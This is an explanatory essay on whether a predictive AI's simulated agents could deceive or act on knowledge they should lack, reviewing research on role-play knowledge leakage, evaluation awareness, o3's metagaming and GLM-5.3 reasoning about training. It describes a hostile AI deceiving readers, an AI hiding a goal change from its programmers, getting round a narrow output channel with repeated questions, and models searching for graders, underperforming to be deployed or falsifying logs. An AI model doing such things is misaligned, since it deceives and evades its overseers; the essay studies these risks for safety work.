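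In this scenario, the hostile AI may foresee that an earlier predictor will show its text to people, so the predictor's model of the AI may include some knowledge of predictors. But the modeled AI doesn't need to believe that a predictor is computing it, because a text written to fool readers in the AI's own time might well fool officials today. A coarse model that represents the AI only as clever and wanting to deceive its readers is enough to produce such a text.

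Hubinger and colleagues discuss several remedies and find gaps in all of them:

- Users can describe a world where powerful AI is less likely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a hostile AI may already exist and could have faked the evidence of the disaster. In the example of Ana's office, any request less likely than about one in ten thousand risks returning the AI's text.
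- Users can replace one ambitious request with many modest ones. But if each has an independent 1% chance of returning text by a hostile AI, a hundred of them will return one such text on average.
- Developers can remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the predictor learns never to predict any. But a hostile AI could persuade people to write what it wants.
- Users can ask only for things that people would plausibly produce. This amounts to calibrating the question, and it gives up everything beyond human ability.

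### Superintelligences far away

An AI could also model a powerful agent that doesn't appear in its data. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an Arbital page by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes four dangers of letting an AI think about alien civilizations that might contain superintelligences.

Two of the dangers require a very detailed model. A simulated superintelligence could break out of the simulation, but only if the model is a working mind that can look for weaknesses. The AI could also commit what Yudkowsky calls mindcrime by simulating sapient beings.

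Another danger depends on what the AI believes about itself. It might conclude that it is probably running in the aliens' simulation and will therefore observe whatever they want it to, much as in the universal prior argument.

The remaining danger, blackmail, is closest to ascribed optimization. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI models a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The first AI predicts that the maximizer will do something terrible unless the first AI adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. It can predict this knowing only what the maximizer wants and how it carries out threats, which could fit into two lines. But the threat works only on an AI that has its own goals and cares about what the maximizer would do, so a predictor without such goals should be immune, though its users might not be if it showed them the threat.

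Yudkowsky recommends designing the first advanced AI not to think about aliens, since no known task requires it to. This would be hard, because such an AI would naturally consider aliens when asking why nobody has seen any. A commenter was unconvinced by the worry about simulated superintelligences, arguing that an AI with so much computing power would already be thinking about how to think, and so would have to judge its own robustness correctly anyway. The reply was to imagine an AI that uses only a fraction of its power by design, but contains a model of a smaller, hostile agent that has no such limit.

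This reply also applies to agents on Earth. A designer can limit how hard a predictor works toward any goal of its own, but answering a question about a ruthless agent may take as much effort as that agent would make. Officials may badly need a forecast about a rival government's AI, even if they can do without forecasts about aliens.

### Containing the modeled agent

Ruthenis, who hopes to build a world model with no agent attached, disagreed with the claim in *Weeping Agents*. If an AI were perfectly boxed with no output channel, or if its whole computation looked like noise to anyone without the key, the box would contain an agent, but nobody outside would have reason to call the box itself an agent. Ruthenis thinks a good enough world model could contain its simulated agents in the same way.

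The answer was that this is mostly a dispute about words, and that nobody is likely to build a system they can't use. Ruthenis then described a box that would be useful. The agent inside produces mathematical proofs, a program checks each one, and a small display shows only those that pass. The agent can provide a valid proof or withhold it, but can't send any other message.

This design works well for proofs because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives two reasons for pessimism about extending the idea. Nobody knows how to formally verify most of what people want from a powerful AI, and the checker may have weaknesses of its own. No program can check that Ana's letter is harmless to read. Containment also addresses the wrong problem in her case, because the modeled Ana never tries to get out and the officials take her letter out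 of the box themselves.

Narrowing the output channel helps, but a patient user can get around this. Suppose the predictor reports only probabilities. Officials could use an ordinary text generator to write a million drafts, then ask whether the draft Ana would choose is in the first half of the list. Each answer halves the list, so if the model of Ana reliably picks the best draft, about twenty questions will find it.

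Ruthenis also suggests not giving the system any data that contain agents. For research on brain uploading or medical treatments, a model of physics and biology might be enough. This would prevent ascribed optimization, if the data could be kept completely free of agents. But the officials couldn't use such a system to learn anything about Ana.

### Barring questions about agents

LawZero instead plans to restrict what users can ask the public version of the Scientist AI. Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two rules may be enough. Users must ask in "fact mode", the form used only for known information in the training data, and they may not ask how agents would behave. The second rule would block a user from asking what an expert chemist in their position would do to make LSD. Another copy of the system would screen the queries and also reject any whose answers are likely to cause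 serious harm.

These rules would block the request for Ana's letter and the twenty questions about the list of drafts. But they apply to the public. Officials with special access would presumably still want to ask about Ana, since they are trying to predict her behavior.

Some factual questions also depend on what agents will do. Fornasiere and colleagues want the Scientist AI to answer questions such as whether a policy will lower carbon emissions. Companies will look for loopholes, so a good forecast may require the AI to find them first. If it answers with a single probability, users won't see the loopholes. But it is also supposed to explain its reasoning, and a good explanation might list them.

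A user can also request optimization without mentioning an agent. "Which route to this compound gives the highest yield?" is a factual question about chemistry, and its answer may be the same as the expert chemist's. Only the screening for harm could block this question. To estimate the harm, the screening system has to predict what the user would do with the answer, so it also needs a model of an agent, although its only output is whether the question is allowed.

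## Evidence from characters played by language models

A character played by a language model is the closest thing to a modeled Ana that anyone can experiment on today. A user types "You are Ana, a policy adviser who wants to save money" and asks what she recommends. This description is about as short as the two-line model, but the language model that writes her answers has learned from an enormous amount of text. If modeled agents can draw on their predictor's knowledge, Ana's answers should reflect things that someone in her position could not know.

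In *Taming Simulators*, Bereska and Gavves (2023) argue that a language model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate whatever produced the text, including its writers' thinking, and that it could simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill. This comparison relies on their view, which they present in a position paper without experiments. The comparison also has weak points.

The biggest problem with this evidence is that a short description can produce a detailed agent model. "You are Harry Potter" is four words long, but it may lead the network to use memories and habits from seven novels. We can't see how much of the character's reasoning the network reproduces, and we can't infer it from the length of the prompt.

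Most of the models in these experiments were also trained further to be helpful, which encourages them to answer questions even when the character couldn't. Bereska and Gavves think that when such training uses rewards, it builds an agent on top of the simulator. A character's reply is also a single piece of text, not a probability averaged over theories, and there is usually no real person to check it against. We can therefore learn a lot from these experiments about borrowed knowledge, but much less about the effect of detail.

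### Characters who know their own future

A language model playing Harry Potter in his first year at school shouldn't be able to say who his wife is. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested for this kind of error with 10,895 computer-generated questions about 14 characters from four series of novels, each fixed at one moment in the story. The prompt told the model not to mention anything that happens later. GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers, using notes on what the character knew at that point.

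In a sample of 600 questions, 200 were about the character's future. GPT-4o handled 46% of those correctly, compared with 90% of the questions about events the character had witnessed. More capable models weren't reliably better on questions about the future. GPT-4 Turbo scored 46.5%, GPT-3.5 29%, and the small Mistral 7B 44.5%.

Giving GPT-4 Turbo relevant passages from the whole series lowered its score to 33.5%. Giving it only passages from before the chosen moment raised the score to just 50%, presumably because the model had already learned the rest of the plot in training.

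A separate step worked far better. The model first identified the book and chapter the question came from. If that chapter was in the character's future, a program added a warning to the prompt, and GPT-4o's score rose to 94.5%. So GPT-4o could place an event on the timeline when asked, but often didn't do so while speaking as Harry. For GPT-3.5, the same step raised the score only to 47.5%.

### The unread message

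These models are now old. It is also hard to control what a model has learned about Harry Potter. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, avoided this problem by using the prompt to supply the information that the character should not have. In one scene, two mechanics mention in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A character who speaks no Spanish overhears them, and a companion asks what they said. The model's prompt includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character understands.

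Each of the 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang's measure, net use, is the share of replies that name the scene's secret minus the share that name the twin's. If the secret is a mirror in a warehouse, and 75 of 100 replies mention the mirror or the warehouse while 3 mention the twin's secret, net use is 72 points. A model that only guesses will name both secrets equally often and score zero.

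Across 11 models that anyone can download, net use averaged 67 points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. Zhang then tested other kinds of secrets with invented characters, and net use was 61 points for actions the character couldn't see and 72 for private messages the character couldn't read. The private messages closely resemble Ana's case, in which the predictor has Monday's email about prices and she has missed it.

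When Zhang asked the models, out of character, whether the character could understand the speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. In the scenes they got right, net use was still 68 points. One character said it couldn't understand the speech, then gave its topic in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

The secrets also affected what characters did. Zhang had four of the models choose between two places to search, in a test like the one psychologists gave people about Vicki's violin. When the hidden fact pointed to place A instead of place B, the characters were 49 to 63 percentage points more likely to search A. The same error would ruin a forecast of Ana's recommendation, because the predictor's knowledge would change what the modeled Ana chooses as well as what she says.

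Models don't always borrow this much, though. Zhang also tested six proprietary models, and five stayed at or below 9 points. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point. They still passed on information the character was allowed to have in about 99% of replies, so their low scores didn't come from refusing to talk. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 points with the list of languages, but only 3 when Zhang let it reason at length before answering.

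Zhang fixed the problem completely by giving the model only what the character can observe. This amounts to restricting the planner to Ana's beliefs. It works well in a game because the software records who can hear whom. Nobody has such a record for Ana, so her predictor would have to guess which emails she has read.

### Ten-year-olds who read too well

A predictor can give its model of a person abilities the person lacks, as well as knowledge. If Ana often misreads cost tables, a predictor that models her as always reading them correctly will mispredict her, even if its model of her has no information that she lacks.

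Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared simulated pupils with real ones, using nearly 72,000 answers to reading questions from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. They asked six language models to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11, and the prompt mentioned that the pupil might make mistakes. The real pupils got 69% of the answers right, and the simulated ones got between 96% and 98.5%. On a test of ten equally hard questions, a pupil who is right 69% of the time would get full marks about 2% of the time, while the best simulated pupil would get full marks 86% of the time.

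The models also made the pupils too similar. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the real spread than any of the six models did.

Researchers who build simulated students for teaching have run into the same problem, which *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls competence leakage. According to *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so the expert's method still shapes its reasoning when it plays a beginner. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people who learn a subject by teaching it to a simulated beginner may stop explaining and accept the beginner's answers if it is too competent.

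Ability that a character gets from the language model is probably harder to remove than knowledge it gets the same way. Filtering the prompt can remove an email, but not the model's ability to read a table. The extra ability is also harder to notice, because a reply that is too clever for Ana may contain only facts she knows.

### Larger models and fuller descriptions

To separate the effect of the predictor's ability from that of the agent model's detail, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other fixed. The predictor is easy to vary. Zhang gave the same scenes to language models of different sizes. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use rose from 14 points for a model with 0.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 83 points for one with 9 billion. In the Gemma-4 family, it rose from 13 points for the smallest model to 70 for the one with 12 billion.

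This is probably because a very small model can't do much with a Spanish sentence, so it has little understanding to reveal. Above that level, size alone doesn't determine the score. The Gemma-4 model with 31 billion parameters scored 46 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages, but 3 when the prompt stated directly that the character hadn't understood. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, scored 71 and 78 points in the two main conditions, about the same as the small models.

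Balog and Bakken also used the same description for all their models, and the stronger models played children slightly worse. Accuracy rose from 95.8% for GPT-4o-mini to 97.4% for GPT-5.4, and from 97.2% to 98.5% between two Gemini models. The differences are small because accuracy was already close to 100%.

The cleanest test of detail would lengthen one character's description step by step while keeping the model the same. Zhang instead swapped one character description for another, which alone raised Qwen3.8-27B's net use from 6 to 72 points. The two descriptions differ in content and style, so we can't attribute the increase to length. Zhang also removed the character description and the account of the scene from the prompts of four models. Net use fell by 11 points for unheard speech and by about 22 for speech the character didn't understand. If anything, fuller descriptions went with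 more leaking, but the deleted text also included the account of the scene.

Another of Zhang's results shows how hard this would be to measure. Changing only the layout of the scene information raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 0 to 96 points, although the layout has nothing to do with how detailed the character is. An experimenter who compared short and long versions of Ana in a single format could easily mistake an effect of formatting for one of detail.

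Balog and Bakken came closer to varying the relevant kind of detail, because they added a step from the child's thinking. Young readers can hold only a few statements in mind at once, so in the second design the language model reads the text, keeps a limited number of statements, and answers the questions from those alone. This brought the simulated scores closer to the real ones for several language models.

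With the same language model, a more detailed model of the child showed less of the language model's own ability. This is probably because the added detail removed information, leaving the language model without the whole text when it answered. The result is evidence against the idea that coarse models are always the safer choice. But a reading test gives a simulated child no reason to think about predictors, so the result doesn't show whether the extra detail would help the child notice one.

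### Saying "I am simulated"

A character can easily say that it is simulated. Language models have learned from a lot of science fiction, so if a story about Ana takes that turn, "none of this is real" may be the most likely next line. Bereska and Gavves mention a chatbot that persuaded a Google engineer in 2022 that it was sentient and asked for help to break out, which they treat as a sign that simulated characters might escape. But a system that has learned how people write about sentient machines would produce the same words whether or not it represented anything about itself.

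Better evidence would show that something inside the system tracks its real situation, or that the system's behavior changes when its situation does. Researchers often look for such evidence by studying whether models recognize tests, because the researchers control which prompts come from tests.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity on prompts that suggested a test and on prompts that suggested ordinary use. The difference between the two averages gave them a direction in the model's activity, which they used as a probe. They then checked how well the probe separated test prompts from ordinary requests among 400 new prompts. They reported that it separated the two better in larger models, and that the improvement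 followed a regular curve. They had left out the Qwen models, which didn't fit the curve, because they suspected that those models had seen test data in training.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put Qwen back in and tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, along with three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. A selection of the results is below, where a probe score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

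| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.87 | 51% |

Neither measure rises steadily with size, and both fall in the Gemma family. Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts. So the claim that bigger models recognize tests better doesn't hold within these families, though none of the models is close to the current frontier.

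The Llama model's internal activity distinguished tests from ordinary requests better than any other model's, but its answers were no better than chance. So if a modeled Ana never mentions that she is in a predictor, we can't conclude that the system lacks that information.

A high probe score is weak evidence of self-representation too. Manek cautions that a probe shows what information someone can read out of a network, not whether the network uses it. Test questions also look different from everyday requests, so a network could distinguish them without representing that it is being tested, just as a mail filter could learn to sort exam papers from shopping lists without believing it was taking an exam.

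### Models that reason about their graders

Stronger evidence comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), for which Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's model o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the rate at which o3 wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included none of these tests. On tests of ability, the rate stayed at zero.

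They use "metagaming" for the broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story in the prompt. For example, when told only that it had a coding task to finish, o3 would speculate about hidden tests that could run afterwards. It sometimes searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

In a question-answering test, o3 learned that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. In a variant, a score *below* the threshold would block it. During training, o3's reasoning about the evaluation increased a lot in the original version but not in the variant. If o3 had only learned to produce phrases about tests, reversing the consequence shouldn't have mattered. The reasoning increased where deliberately doing badly could get the model deployed, which suggests that it was connected to the choice of whether to do badly. The OpenAI researchers also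 cite earlier work that found that o3's recognition of tests causally affected how often it misbehaved.

o3's self-representation was still muddled. It often used "training" and "evaluation" interchangeably, and "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for almost anything related to safety testing. The researchers also found a little metagaming in samples of real use, but in the confirmed cases the model never showed awareness that it was in real use.

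Later training made o3's metagaming harder to study. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% by the time of release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't tell whether o3 had started to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

Because o3 was one model facing the same tests at the start and end of training, neither a larger network nor a more detailed description of its role can explain the rise from 2% to 20.6%. The cause was presumably something in the training, which rewarded results.

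A more recent case goes beyond recognizing a test. It is described in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a post from the testing organization Apollo Research. While reading through routine tests of GLM-5.3, the researchers noticed the model occasionally reasoning that developers might train future models on its present output, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It then took this into account in deciding what to do. The researchers hadn't tried to provoke this reasoning, and it appeared in tests that mentioned neither training nor future models.

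This comes close to the reasoning that would let a modeled agent use an output channel. GLM-5.3 considered where its output would go and what effect it would have there, though the prompt didn't suggest this. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could protect them in the same way. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

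GLM-5.3 isn't much like Ana, though, because it was reasoning as an AI model, and for an AI model the belief that developers may train on its output is sensible. It didn't have to work out that its life in a ministry was false. Its case is closer to a predictor reasoning about itself than to a modeled person noticing the predictor. If the guess about reward is right, LawZero's rule that training must never reward an answer for its effects would remove one source of the habit.

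### A test for Ana

The two kinds of evidence suggest how a coarse Ana could act on being simulated. Zhang's characters used secrets that only the model had, and models like o3 and GLM-5.3 can reason about who will read or grade their output. If one of these models played Ana, its ideas about its readers could affect her decisions just as the unread message did, even if her description didn't mention predictors. None of these experiments tests whether this happens.

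An experimenter could test this by writing the two questions about Ana as a pair of Zhang's twin scenes, one in which officials will read the forecast and one in which someone will delete it unread. Running both scenes with a one-line description of Ana and again with a ten-page one, in many different layouts, would show whether the fuller description makes any difference between her recommendations larger or smaller.
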